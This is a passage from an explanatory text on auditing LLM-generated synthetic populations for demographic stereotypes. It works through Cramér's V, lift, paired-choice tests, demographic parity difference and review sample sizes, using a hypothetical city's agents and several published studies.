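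Few people who generate teaching cases count which kinds of patients appear in them. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (2026), a review of 72 studies, found that 56 relied on expert review and only four tested for bias statistically. Twenty-two of the studies evaluated ten cases or fewer. Experts most often judged whether the cases were clinically accurate, but a set of accurate cases can still have a skewed mix of patients.

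## Checking profiles for stereotypes

A synthetic population can have the right number of agents in every group and still misrepresent those groups. Say the city has corrected its counts, so that 400 of its 10,000 agents belong to the group and 60 of those are disabled. The auditors still have to check how the profiles portray these 400 agents. A program can count the fields with fixed categories, such as occupation. The rest of each profile is free text, such as a life story, which is harder to check.

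### Cramér's V on the city's agents

Suppose each profile has a field for whether the agent trusts public officials. The table gives the number of agents in each category and, in brackets, the number the auditors would expect if distrust were unrelated to group membership. For example, 22.8% of all agents distrust officials, so the auditors would expect about 91 agents in a group of 400 to distrust them.

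| | Distrusts officials | Trusts officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 360 (91) | 40 (309) | 400 |
| Not in the group | 1,920 (2,189) | 7,680 (7,411) | 9,600 |
| Total | 2,280 | 7,720 | 10,000 |

To calculate Cramér's V, the auditors first square the gap between the actual and expected count in each cell, divide by the expected count, and add up the results:

χ² = 268.8²/91.2 + 268.8²/308.8 + 268.8²/2,188.8 + 268.8²/7,411.2 ≈ 1,069

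They then divide by the number of agents and take the square root. (The formula also divides by the smaller number of categories minus one, which is 1 here.)

V = √(1,069 / 10,000) ≈ 0.33

Cramér's V, which measures how strongly a trait is associated with a group, can understate a stereotype when the group is small. If a group makes up 4% of the agents, and 90% of its members distrust officials compared with 20% of everyone else, V is about 0.33, which looks moderate. If the group made up half the agents, the same percentages would give a V of 0.70. Lift works better for small groups. It divides the share of the group that has a trait by the share of all agents that have it, which gives 90 / 22.8, or about 3.9, for the smaller group.

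The auditors can't tell from either number whether the agents are stereotypes. If a survey found that 45% of the group's real members and 20% of everyone else distrust officials, a perfect copy of the city would have a V of 0.12 and a lift of 2.1. The auditors should compare their agents with those figures, not with a V of zero. In this example, the generator has doubled a real tendency.

### The Persona Brainstorm Audit

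In their Persona Brainstorm Audit, Cao and colleagues calculated V for 16 pairs of attributes in each model's profiles, pairing each of name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation with social class, education, occupation and main interest. They rescaled the scores because the same V can be a small effect in one table and a large one in another. On their scale, a score below 0.33 is low bias and a score above 1.0 is very high.

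Newer models were not consistently fairer. The table averages their scores for five successive OpenAI models:

| Model | All 16 pairs | Name | Gender | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

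The gender score barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the other three rose sharply. GPT-5 tied ethnicity more closely to occupation and interests than GPT-4o did, but its profiles would probably look more varied to a reader. It used 1,128 different ethnicity labels, compared with GPT-4o's 57, and only three of its 10,000 profiles were duplicates.

Because the method treats any association as bias, Korea's actual workforce would score as highly biased. Stereotyped populations can also pass. Cao and colleagues suggest requiring a rescaled score below 1.0 before deployment, and the city's agents would meet it even though they show twice the group's actual distrust.

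A total score is also a poor measure of any particular stereotype. GPT-5 scored worse than GPT-4o on gender and occupation (1.07 against 0.94), yet a smaller share of its nurses were women (86% against 98%).

The prompt is another reason for caution. The model has to write 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, so it can make each person contrast with those already on the list. A generator that writes one profile at a time from given attributes works differently. The audit is a reasonable way to compare models under one prompt, but the city would have to calculate V for its own agents.

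Checking combinations of attributes can expose bias that checking each attribute alone misses. In the audit, gender and sexual orientation each had only a low or medium association with social class. But six of the models, including GPT-5, put bisexual men in the lower class at high rates, while most models made bisexual women mainly middle class.

For example, suppose 5% of men and 5% of women in a population are bisexual, and that 60% of the bisexual men, 20% of the bisexual women and 40% of everyone else are lower class. Overall, 40% of bisexual people would be lower class, the same as everyone else. The rates for men and women would also be close, at 41% and 39%. An auditor who checked gender and sexual orientation separately would therefore find almost no difference in class.

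### Raising a personality score

Auditors can only calculate V for attributes that the profiles record. *The Personality Trap* describes a test that also works when the finished profile leaves out the attribute of interest. The researchers took 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test and had five models turn each set into a person, with a biography and demographic details. They then altered the answers to give every set the maximum score for psychoticism, left the other answers alone, and had the models write new people. (Psychoticism is a personality trait that psychologists connect with aggression and antisocial behaviour. It is not a diagnosis.)

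| Model | Non-binary, before and after | LGBTQ+, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% → 89% | 30% → 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% → 97% | 3% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% → 0.4% | 0.02% → 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The researchers knew of no evidence that LGBTQ+ people score higher for psychoticism. They worry that some models treat these identities as a sign that something is wrong with a person.

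GPT-4o may have inferred that an unconventional person is probably non-binary, which is still a stereotype but a somewhat milder one than the researchers fear. The six questions on the psychoticism scale cover debt, drugs, mistakes at work, whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether to follow society's rules. None mentions cruelty or violence, and the altered answers describe someone unconventional.

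One pair of profiles fits this reading. GPT-4o used the original answers to describe Alex as a 34-year-old straight woman who works as a writer in Boston and holds centrist views. After the change, it described Alex as a 29-year-old non-binary freelance artist in Portland, Oregon, with progressive politics and a strong moral compass.

The effect would be smaller in practice, because nobody simulates a population in which everyone has the maximum score, and the original answers averaged 0.85 out of 6. Those answers also came from GPT-4o, not from people. The test shows that a link exists and in which direction, but not how much it would distort an ordinary population.

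A model can also pass this kind of test by making all its agents alike. Llama 3.2 3B showed no shift because it made every agent a straight White man both times. Auditors therefore also need to count the agents in each group. The city could run its own version of the test by changing only the group label in the generator's instructions and comparing the details the model adds.

### Turning stories back into fields

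When most of a profile is free text, a program can extract categories from the text and count them. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 650,000 short stories written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt set a situation, such as a job interview, and one attribute of the main character, such as religion. Three models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The study kept the combinations of attributes that appeared at least twice as often as they would if the attributes were independent (a lift of at least 2) and that were unlikely to be due to chance.

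A high lift can be harmless, as it is between farming and living in the countryside. The researchers therefore asked 247 people in Britain whether each combination reinforces a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it is common in reality. The raters judged about 15% of the combinations harmful. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, as did most of the models in Cao and colleagues' study. Twelve linked Jewish characters with finance. Some of these models score close to 100% on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so a good BBQ score is not a reason to skip checking the profiles.

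About half of the harmful combinations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. A city that generates profiles in two languages should check the profiles in both.

In the same study, telling a model to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful combinations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Cao and colleagues tried an instruction that asked for both, and none of their 16 scores improved significantly. The two studies measured different things, so the results don't strictly conflict. Developers who add such an instruction should rerun the check to see whether it worked.

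### Comparing words and reading closely

Extraction finds only what is on the list of categories. To study the wording itself, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, collected 756 self-descriptions from 126 people in the United States, who each answered six questions, such as "Please describe your average day." They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of each participant. They used four versions of the prompt, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, country of birth and relationship status, which produced 1,512 synthetic people.

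One of their methods finds the words that distinguish a group's texts from those of a comparison group, in this case White agents. For each word, it compares the odds of meeting that word in the two sets of texts:

z = [ln(odds in the group's texts) − ln(odds in the comparison texts)] / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the number of times the word occurs in each set. The full version also adjusts for how common the word is overall, which prevents rare words from getting extreme scores. Suppose the city compares 80,000 words about the group with 80,000 words about other agents, and "proud" occurs 240 times in the first set and 60 times in the second. Then z is about 9.6, far above the usual cut-off of 1.96. About one word in 20 would pass that cut-off by chance in either direction, so auditors should concentrate on the highest scores. They should also count how many profiles contain the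 word, in case a few profiles repeat it many times.

The most distinctive words for Black agents included "resilience", "jazz", "justice" and "atlanta". For Asian agents they included "immigrant" and "kimchi", for Hispanic agents "abuela" and "salsa", and for White agents "hiking", "kids" and "town". When real people described themselves, the prominent words in every racial group were ordinary ones such as "work", "people" and "time".

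One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about raising five children alone, her poor health, and volunteering to help patients and young people. Given her age, sex, occupation and relationship status, GPT-4o wrote instead about her resilience as often the only woman and person of colour in the room. The passage is plausible and would probably survive a quick review, but close reading shows that it bases her whole character on her race and sex.

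The comparison is not entirely fair, because every prompt stated the agent's race, while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. That could explain why "black" and "asian" were distinctive words, as "white" was for White agents, but it doesn't explain the references to jazz or kimchi.

Comparing the models' own groups avoids this problem, because all their prompts had the same form. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured how much the texts within each group differed in meaning. With only race in the prompt, White agents scored 1.68 for variety, Black agents 1.39, Hispanic agents 1.19, and Asian and American Indian agents about 1.1. The human groups all scored between 1.86 and 1.97. (The scale appears to be double that of the printed formula, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Identical prompts within each group would be expected to produce less variety than real people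 show. Since this applied to White agents too, the models evidently represent Asian and American Indian people more narrowly than White people.

### Favourable stereotypes

Existing software that screens text for toxicity (insults, threats and hatred) or sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) can miss stereotypes, because it is built to detect hostility and many stereotypes are compliments.

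Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored all the self-descriptions with a standard sentiment program, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Group | Written by models | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Asian | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Black | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| White | 0.91 | 0.81 |

A filter for negative descriptions would pass every group. An auditor who compared the averages might conclude that the models slightly favour minorities. American Indian agents had the most positive descriptions and some of the most uniform. The researchers call this pattern "benevolent bias". Praising someone's resilience assumes that they have suffered, and a population in which nearly every member of a minority is proud and resilient leaves out those who are bored, content or mainly interested in their work. The city could also overlook people who would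 struggle to cope with a cut in benefits.

Filters can miss unfavourable stereotypes as well. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) tested whether ready-made classifiers could detect texts that stigmatise mental illness. Given a stigmatising text and a non-stigmatising one, the toxicity score would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentiment and hate-speech scores were not significantly related to stigma.

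The problem persists in more recent models. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, studied 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 about everyday matters such as online banking. The title is a good example, since it praises Margaret but assumes that people her age don't usually want change. Many stories treated older people's achievements as surprising, and in some a younger character made decisions for them.

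Sojib and colleagues combined close reading with counting. They had another model record who solved the main problem in each story and whether a younger person gave substantial help. Similarly, if the city's readers notice that relatives often make decisions for members of the group, a program could count how many profiles show this, both inside and outside the group.

### Life stories that hide the assumption

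Developers often add life stories to make agents less dependent on demographics. This can work when the stories come from real people, but stories that a model invents from demographics can repeat the same assumptions in a form that is harder to recognise.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, uses 100 simulated users. Within each level of suicide risk, its developers assigned the other characteristics randomly and independently, so any association between, for example, gender and financial stress should be due to chance, and a check with V would find little. But GPT-5.2 then wrote parts of each user's biography and could have introduced stereotypes there. Clinicians checked the finished list, but the developers still warn that stereotyping is a concrete risk, particularly for people with several overlapping identities.

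*Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for designers with 1,000 agents. Each agent's demographics come from census data, and a model expands them into a life story several times as long. The agent then answers questions about its tastes and produces images to match. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this process "may launder stereotypical associations into fluent individual narratives", and that they did not do a formal bias audit.

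People can find a reason for almost any choice in an agent's life story, so a choice that comes from a group assumption can look like a personal quirk. When one of the tool's agents suggested a caffeine molecule for a coffee festival poster, a designer thought the idea made sense because the agent had a background in engineering. If the city's generator gives one member of the group a bad experience at a benefits office, her distrust of officials seems well founded, even if the generator has given nearly all 400 members a similar story.

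In another case, two designers working on a mascot for a beauty exhibition changed the gender of the agents they were consulting, and the agents suggested robots for the first time. The designers were delighted and adopted the idea. Choi and colleagues had relied on designers' judgement as the main safeguard against stereotypes, but they note that the surprise that made the robots appealing may have come from a gender stereotype. They propose that the tool should warn designers when an idea comes mostly from one demographic group, which would in effect be an automatic check of lift.

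The city could test its own life stories by generating several for the same profile, changing only the group label, and comparing the events as well as the words. The table below shows what each kind of check can contribute.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V | Strong links between two fields across the population | Exaggeration in small groups, unless auditors also know the real V |
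| Lift, compared with a survey | A trait that is too common in one group | Traits with no field or no survey data |
| Changing one input | Details that a model adds because of that input | Bias in a model that writes the same kind of person every time |
| Extracting fields from text | Repeated jobs, incomes and family roles | Tone, and anything not on the list of categories |
| Comparing words | Vocabulary that sets one group apart | The same assumption in varied wording |
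| Close reading | Condescension, and characters who never make their own decisions | How common the pattern is |
| Toxicity and sentiment filters | Insults and hostile descriptions | Favourable stereotypes |

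## Checking how agents of different groups behave

The city's agents may still act like stereotypes once the simulation starts, even if the counts in their profiles are right and the auditors have found no trait that is more common among the group's 400 agents than the survey supports. A profile can't answer every question in advance. It may give a woman's job, income and children without indicating whether she would appeal if the city stopped her benefit. The model that plays her has to decide, and if it relies on her group membership, the fault will appear only in her choice.

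This can happen even when every detail in a profile is true. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated real Americans by giving each agent one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their agents then took part in 19 new studies. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (opposite ends of the range), these agents differed from their human counterparts by 0.252 on average, but they differed from agents given only 14 demographic details by just 0.132. Part of that similarity comes from using the same model, since the detailed agents also differed from agents with no profile by only 0.175. Still, adding demographics alone narrowed that difference from 0.175 to 0.132, which suggests that the model relied heavily on them even when it had 500 other answers.

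### The paired test and its noise

To look for this, auditors can put agents from different groups in the same situation and compare their choices. They write a situation with two reasonable options, give it to the same number of agents from each group, and shuffle the order of the options. They then calculate the demographic parity difference (DPD):

DPD = highest group's choice rate − lowest group's choice rate

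If 12 of 20 agents from the group would appeal, compared with 17 of 20 other agents, the DPD is 85% − 60%, or 25 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain this difference, a program simulates thousands of runs in which every group has the same true appeal rate. If fewer than 5% of those runs produce a DPD at least as large as the observed one, the auditors call the difference statistically significant.

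A gap of 25 points sounds large, but with so few agents it could easily be chance. If both groups have a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.158

or about 16 points. With 200 agents per group it falls to 5 points.

Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. Chance raises the measured rates of some groups and lowers others, and the DPD is the difference between the highest and the lowest. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several measures of the gaps between groups are too high on average for this reason. The table gives approximate figures for groups that all have a true rate of 50%.

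| Groups compared | Average DPD by chance, 20 agents each | DPD needed for significance, 20 agents each | Average DPD by chance, 200 agents each | DPD needed for significance, 200 agents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 points | 31 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 19 points | 37 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 6 | 28 points | 45 points | 9 points | 14 points |

A small test also misses real differences. If the true rates in two groups are 40% and 60%, a test with 20 agents per group will fail to detect the gap about three times out of four. The city need not accept this, because it can question all 400 agents from the group, which reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points. For the 60 disabled members, the standard error is still about 6.5 points.

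More agents don't help if their answers depend on how the auditors ask the questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reversed the order of the options in questions from an American social survey. About 10% of the answers from two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when the researchers repeated the questions unchanged. The city should therefore test each choice it cares about with several situations and wordings.

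The paired test for agents comes from *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025). The researchers had models write 100 profiles for each gender, race and political ideology in each of four situations, such as deciding whether to evacuate before a possible flood. With GPT-4o, groups differed significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of situation and attribute, and the average demographic parity difference (DPD) was 55 points. When agents were advised not to join a protest, 99 of 100 Asian agents stayed away, while all Black and all Native American agents joined.

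Li and colleagues would have missed most of this if they had only asked the model directly. When they asked GPT-4o to guess a person's group from a choice that person had made, they found a significant bias in only one of the 12 combinations.

A low DPD isn't necessarily good either. The much older GPT-3 averaged only 7 points, largely because most of its agents made the same choice regardless of whom they were meant to represent.

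The results also depended on which attribute the profile mentioned. On average, 73% of the agents defined by gender evacuated, but only 39% of those defined by politics did. These rates can't both describe the same population, since everyone with political views also has a gender. An auditor should therefore test the full profiles that the simulation will use.

### How the Atlas found 506 disparities

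Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, extended the test to everyday life. They paired each of 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, they had GPT-5.4 write a dilemma with two reasonable options. They instructed it to write dilemmas in which a model's own associations might make agents from different groups choose differently, without hinting at the attribute under test.

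GPT-5.4 then wrote 20 profiles per group and played the agents. If the groups did not differ significantly, it received the DPD and p-value and tried a new situation, up to a limit of three attempts. Two researchers read the successful situations and removed 26 that gave away the attribute and three that made little sense. This left 506 cases. (Alexander and colleagues later asked 500 people which cases most deserved review.)

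In one case about a painful rash, the agent could book a same-day appointment through an app or call a smaller clinic nearby. Eighteen of the 20 Asian agents booked through the app, while all 20 Native American and all 20 Pacific Islander agents called the clinic. In another case, all the liberal agents used their building's shared digital reminders and all the very conservative ones kept a paper planner.

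The 506 cases do not show how common such differences are, because GPT-5.4 wrote the situations to draw them out. Nobody knows how often they would arise in situations chosen for other reasons. Some cases may also be due to chance, since the search tried new situations when it found no disparity and did not adjust its p-values for the repeated attempts. If no groups truly differed, three attempts at the 5% level would still produce a "significant" result in about 14% of pairings, or roughly 115 of the 804. The Atlas has more than four times as many, so most of its cases probably reflect something real about GPT-5.4.

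Alexander and colleagues gave 306 of the cases to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max to see whether they were specific to GPT-5.4. The groups' choice rates had a positive rank correlation with those under GPT-5.4 in 92.8% of cases with Gemini and 94.1% with Qwen. Random orderings would produce a positive correlation about half the time. On a stricter test, the same two groups were furthest apart as under GPT-5.4 in only 53% to 54% of cases.

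The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three models used the same profiles, which GPT-5.4 had written. The instructions for each profile included a question about the dilemma itself. For the rash, the profile had to describe whether the person prioritised "a clearly available appointment or a more familiar point of contact". GPT-5.4 answered that question knowing only the person's race, and any competent model given its answer would probably make the matching choice. The replication shows that the profiles lead different models to similar choices, but not that Gemini or Qwen would have written similar profiles.

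Li and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's agents in the flood situation differed significantly by gender and race when their profiles covered how likely they were to evacuate. The differences disappeared when the profiles left this out, or when agents had only a name and a group label.

The city can find the source of a difference between groups by swapping only the group label in its finished profiles and running the agents again. If the agents' choices change, the model playing them is reacting to the label. If they don't, the difference comes from the rest of the profile, and the auditors should check the generator that produced the profiles.

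### What happens when models add more detail

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested how model-written detail affects a whole population. The researchers started with census data on age, sex, race and state. They then had models add income and occupation from fixed lists, then political affiliation and leisure interests, and finally a free description of the person. Six openly available models together generated about a million profiles.

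In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the profiles with only census data came closest to the actual results. Each addition to the profiles moved the simulated voters further left. The Democratic sweep of 2024 mentioned earlier came from the free descriptions, with Llama 3.1 70B used both to generate them and to simulate the votes. The shift to the left also appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data. One model, Yi-34B, leaned right instead.

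The descriptions may explain some of the drift. As the models wrote more, the descriptions became more positive, often using words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. The agents also shifted towards greener cars and humanities degrees, and towards choosing *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the added text changed the agents' choices, but not that it made them less accurate.

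A paired test might not detect a shift like this. If 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, but 70% and 90% of the corresponding agents do, the DPD is 20 points in both cases. Auditors therefore have to check each group's rate as well as the gap.

Detail from real people seems to have the opposite effect. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and surveyed them for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since updated with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents built from both the interviews and the surveys matched people's answers to a social survey 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for agents built from demographics. Combining the interviews and surveys also removed 60% of the excess link between attitudes and political ideology.

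Peng and colleagues found that real detail did not significantly improve accuracy (0.748 against 0.746 on their scale). Park and colleagues found a larger benefit, most likely because their agents had seen the person's other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. The city's question about appeals is also new, so the city should expect a smaller benefit than Park and colleagues found.

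### Groups whose members all choose alike

In 48.6% of the Atlas's cases, at least one group was unanimous. A group of 20 agents can agree by chance, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the groups are too uniform. If 90% of each of six racial groups truly preferred one option, at least one group would be unanimous about 54% of the time. The search also tended to select such cases, because a unanimous group usually widens the gap between groups. Auditors need more agents and a human comparison group to tell whether a group is too uniform.

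In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared answers from 3,200 people in 16 demographic groups with answers from four 2023 models told to respond as members of those groups. Both answered open questions, as members of the group, about subjects such as immigration and life in America. The models' answers were almost always less varied. For example, the models often described being non-binary in terms of people ignoring one's pronouns, while the human participants pointed out that non-binary people use different pronouns and disagree about who counts as non-binary.

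Wang and colleagues attributed this fault to training, which rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, so it tends to give a group's most typical answer repeatedly. They expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same fault, and recent evidence supports this prediction. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared three current models with American survey respondents. In the table, a value of 1 means the model matches real people.

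| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Spread of answers within each party |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (one survey only) | 2.2 | 0.41 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two separate samples of real people, both figures were between 0.98 and 1.09, so sampling error can't explain the models' results. GPT-6.1-Sol had the widest gap and the least variety, but it answered all the questions at once, while the other models answered them separately.

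Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The model began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Bang and colleagues found that a higher temperature, invented life stories and instructions to be diverse all made answers look more varied, but mostly by making each agent less consistent. With Qwen, the agents' consistency when asked twice fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

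An audit that checks only the choice rate can't detect whether agents differ from one another in lasting ways. Suppose 70% of the group's real members would appeal. In one simulation, 70% of the agents always say they would appeal and 30% always say they wouldn't. In another, every agent has a 70% chance of saying yes each time it is asked. Both simulations produce the right rate. When the auditors ask again, every agent in the first simulation repeats its answer, but only about 58% in the second do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Because the agents in the second simulation have no lasting differences, the city couldn't use them to find out which people would need help with an appeal.

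Checking one question at a time can miss uniformity in how agents' answers go together. Bang and colleagues found that agents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The city should therefore check combinations of choices, such as whether the agents who would appeal are always the ones who would complain to a councillor.

### Deciding when a difference is a fault

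Real groups sometimes behave differently. Li and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found several studies in which women were more likely than men to evacuate before a disaster. A planner who removed that difference from a simulation would get a worse forecast.

Li and colleagues drew six predictions from this research, and GPT-4o's agents differed in the predicted direction every time. But one prediction, that men would choose to become astronauts over plumbers more often than women, involved the only combination in which GPT-4o's groups did not differ significantly. The researchers call the agents' differences "markedly amplified" in the abstract, but acknowledge that they couldn't compare the sizes with those in the human studies, which had used different situations.

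Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the size of group differences in people and models, using the same survey questions for both. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, and up to about 67% among the agents. Across the American questions, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times as wide among Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents as among people. The 2.3 figure is probably too high, because the human gaps came from thousands of answers and the agents' gaps from only about 100 per question, and small samples widen gaps by chance. The result for banks is more reliable, because with seven political categories and 100 answers, chance alone would explain only about 6% of the variation.

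A model can also miss a real difference or reverse it. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers recorded their predictions before questioning real people. The agents got the direction of group differences right for three of the four attributes tested. But they predicted almost no difference in how long city and country residents kept their windows open, when city residents kept them open longer. They also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a much shorter time than White respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

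The city therefore needs to know what real people would choose. Suppose a survey finds that 50% of the group and 65% of everyone else would appeal if they lost their benefits. The table shows how the DPD could mislead the auditors.

| Agents in the group who appeal | Other agents who appeal | DPD | Compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15 points | Correct |
| 65% | 65% | 0 points | A real difference is missing |
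| 65% | 50% | 15 points | The difference is reversed |
| 75% | 90% | 15 points | Both rates are too high |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | The difference is exaggerated |

An auditor who chose the simulation with the lowest DPD would pick the one that erased a real difference. An auditor who checked only whether the DPD matched the survey's would accept two wrong simulations along with the correct one.

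The exaggerated simulation could do the most harm. In the earlier example, 12,000 members of the group and 48,000 other people lose benefits. According to the survey, 37,200 people would appeal, 6,000 of them from the group. The simulation predicts 40,800 appeals, only about 10% too many, but just 2,400 from the group. If the city relied on that figure when hiring advisers who speak the group's language, it would hire fewer than half the number it needed.

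The city already plans to survey about 660 members of the group about their incomes, so it could add the question about appeals at little cost. It would also need to ask a similar number of other residents, and could then measure the gap to within about five points. The survey would expose an error of 30 points, even though some people won't respond and others won't do what they say they would. If the city can't ask real people, it should plan for a range of appeal rates in each group rather than rely on the agents' figures.

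## How many agents people can review, and what a sample can show

Programs can do most of the counting in an audit, but someone still has to read profiles to notice condescension or a hidden assumption about a group in a life story. If each profile takes three minutes, one person could read the city's 10,000 profiles in 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. A million would take 50,000 hours, about 25 years.

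Some recent populations are far larger than that. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe a collection of 8.3 billion profiles, all generated and stored, for testing websites, apps and chatbots. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, built 500 million simulated households to study spending and debt. In one experiment, 12 million of these households each decided twice whether to buy something on credit, which took 14 graphics processors just under four hours. Reading those 12 million profiles at three minutes each would take 600,000 hours. Some profiles would take longer to read. A complete MatrAIx profile has 1,290 attributes, which would take more than 21 minutes at one second each.

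Auditors rarely need to review a whole collection of agents. MatrAIx draws a separate set for each study, and only those agents affect the result. In its developers' own tests, a set usually had about 1,000 agents, which would take 50 hours to read at three minutes each.

For both MatrAIx and S²-MAS, six people rated 100 profiles. The MatrAIx raters gave an average of 4.1 out of 5, but all 100 profiles came from real people's biographies, reviews and survey answers. None was synthetic, although synthetic profiles make up more than 99.9% of the collection. The S²-MAS raters saw only profiles derived from surveys. Both groups judged how faithfully a profile reflected its source, not whether it stereotyped anyone. MatrAIx also has 21 automatic rules for detecting contradictions, but a stereotyped profile may contain none. The rules rejected about one in 42,000 of the original records.

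### HAG's sample of 92

Chen and colleagues give a formula for how many items their ten sociology doctoral students should check. It starts with the sample needed for a very large population:

n₀ = (Z × σ / E)² = (1.96 × 1.0 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, σ is the assumed standard deviation of the ratings, and E is the acceptable error in their average, here 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A second step, the finite-population correction, reduces the sample when the population, M, is small:

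n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / M)

For 2,000 agents, this gives a sample of 92. The city's 10,000 agents would need a sample of 96, and so would 8.3 billion, because the precision of an average depends on the sample size and, when the population is large, hardly at all on the population size.

Chen and colleagues call their value for σ conservative, but ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 would have a standard deviation of 2, which would raise the sample to 384. More seriously, the formula is designed to estimate an average, and rare faults barely change an average. If reviewers gave every sound agent a 4 and every stereotyped one a 1, each percentage point of stereotyped agents would lower the average by 0.03, so nearly 7% of the agents could be stereotyped before the average fell by 0.2. That would be about 670 agents in the city, more than the whole group should contain.

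The students were not looking for stereotypes either. Besides the inferred benchmark, they checked GPT-4o's ratings of the agents, using the same instructions as the model. The criteria for individual agents were whether their attributes were consistent and realistic for the topic, so an agent who fits a common stereotype could easily get full marks. The students' 92% agreement with the model therefore doesn't show that HAG's agents are free of stereotypes.

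### The chance of finding at least one fault

To work out what a sample can find, let p be the share of agents with a fault and s the reviewers' sensitivity, which is the chance that they recognise the fault when they see it. Each agent they read has a probability ps of revealing a fault and 1 − ps of revealing nothing. The chance that all n agents reveal nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

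1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The table applies this to a sample of 96 and shows how many agents reviewers would have to read for a 95% chance of finding a fault. The 50% sensitivity is only an illustration.

| Share of agents with the fault | Chance with 96 agents, perfect reviewers | Chance with 96 agents, 50% sensitivity | Agents needed, perfect reviewers | Agents needed, 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
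| 5% | 99% | 91% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 62% | 38% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 5% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A sample of 96 will probably reveal common faults but miss rare ones. The formula slightly overstates how many agents must be read when the population is small, because each agent read is removed from those still to be checked. In the city, a fault in 0.1% of agents affects ten of the 10,000. The formula gives a sample of 3,000, but reviewers who miss nothing would need to read only about 2,600, which would still take 130 hours.

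Auditors can use the same reasoning when they find no faults. If (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%, p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. When reviewers who recognise every fault find none in 96 agents, the auditors can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the population, or about 300 of the city's agents, has a fault. If reviewers recognise only half the faults, the limit doubles to about 6%.

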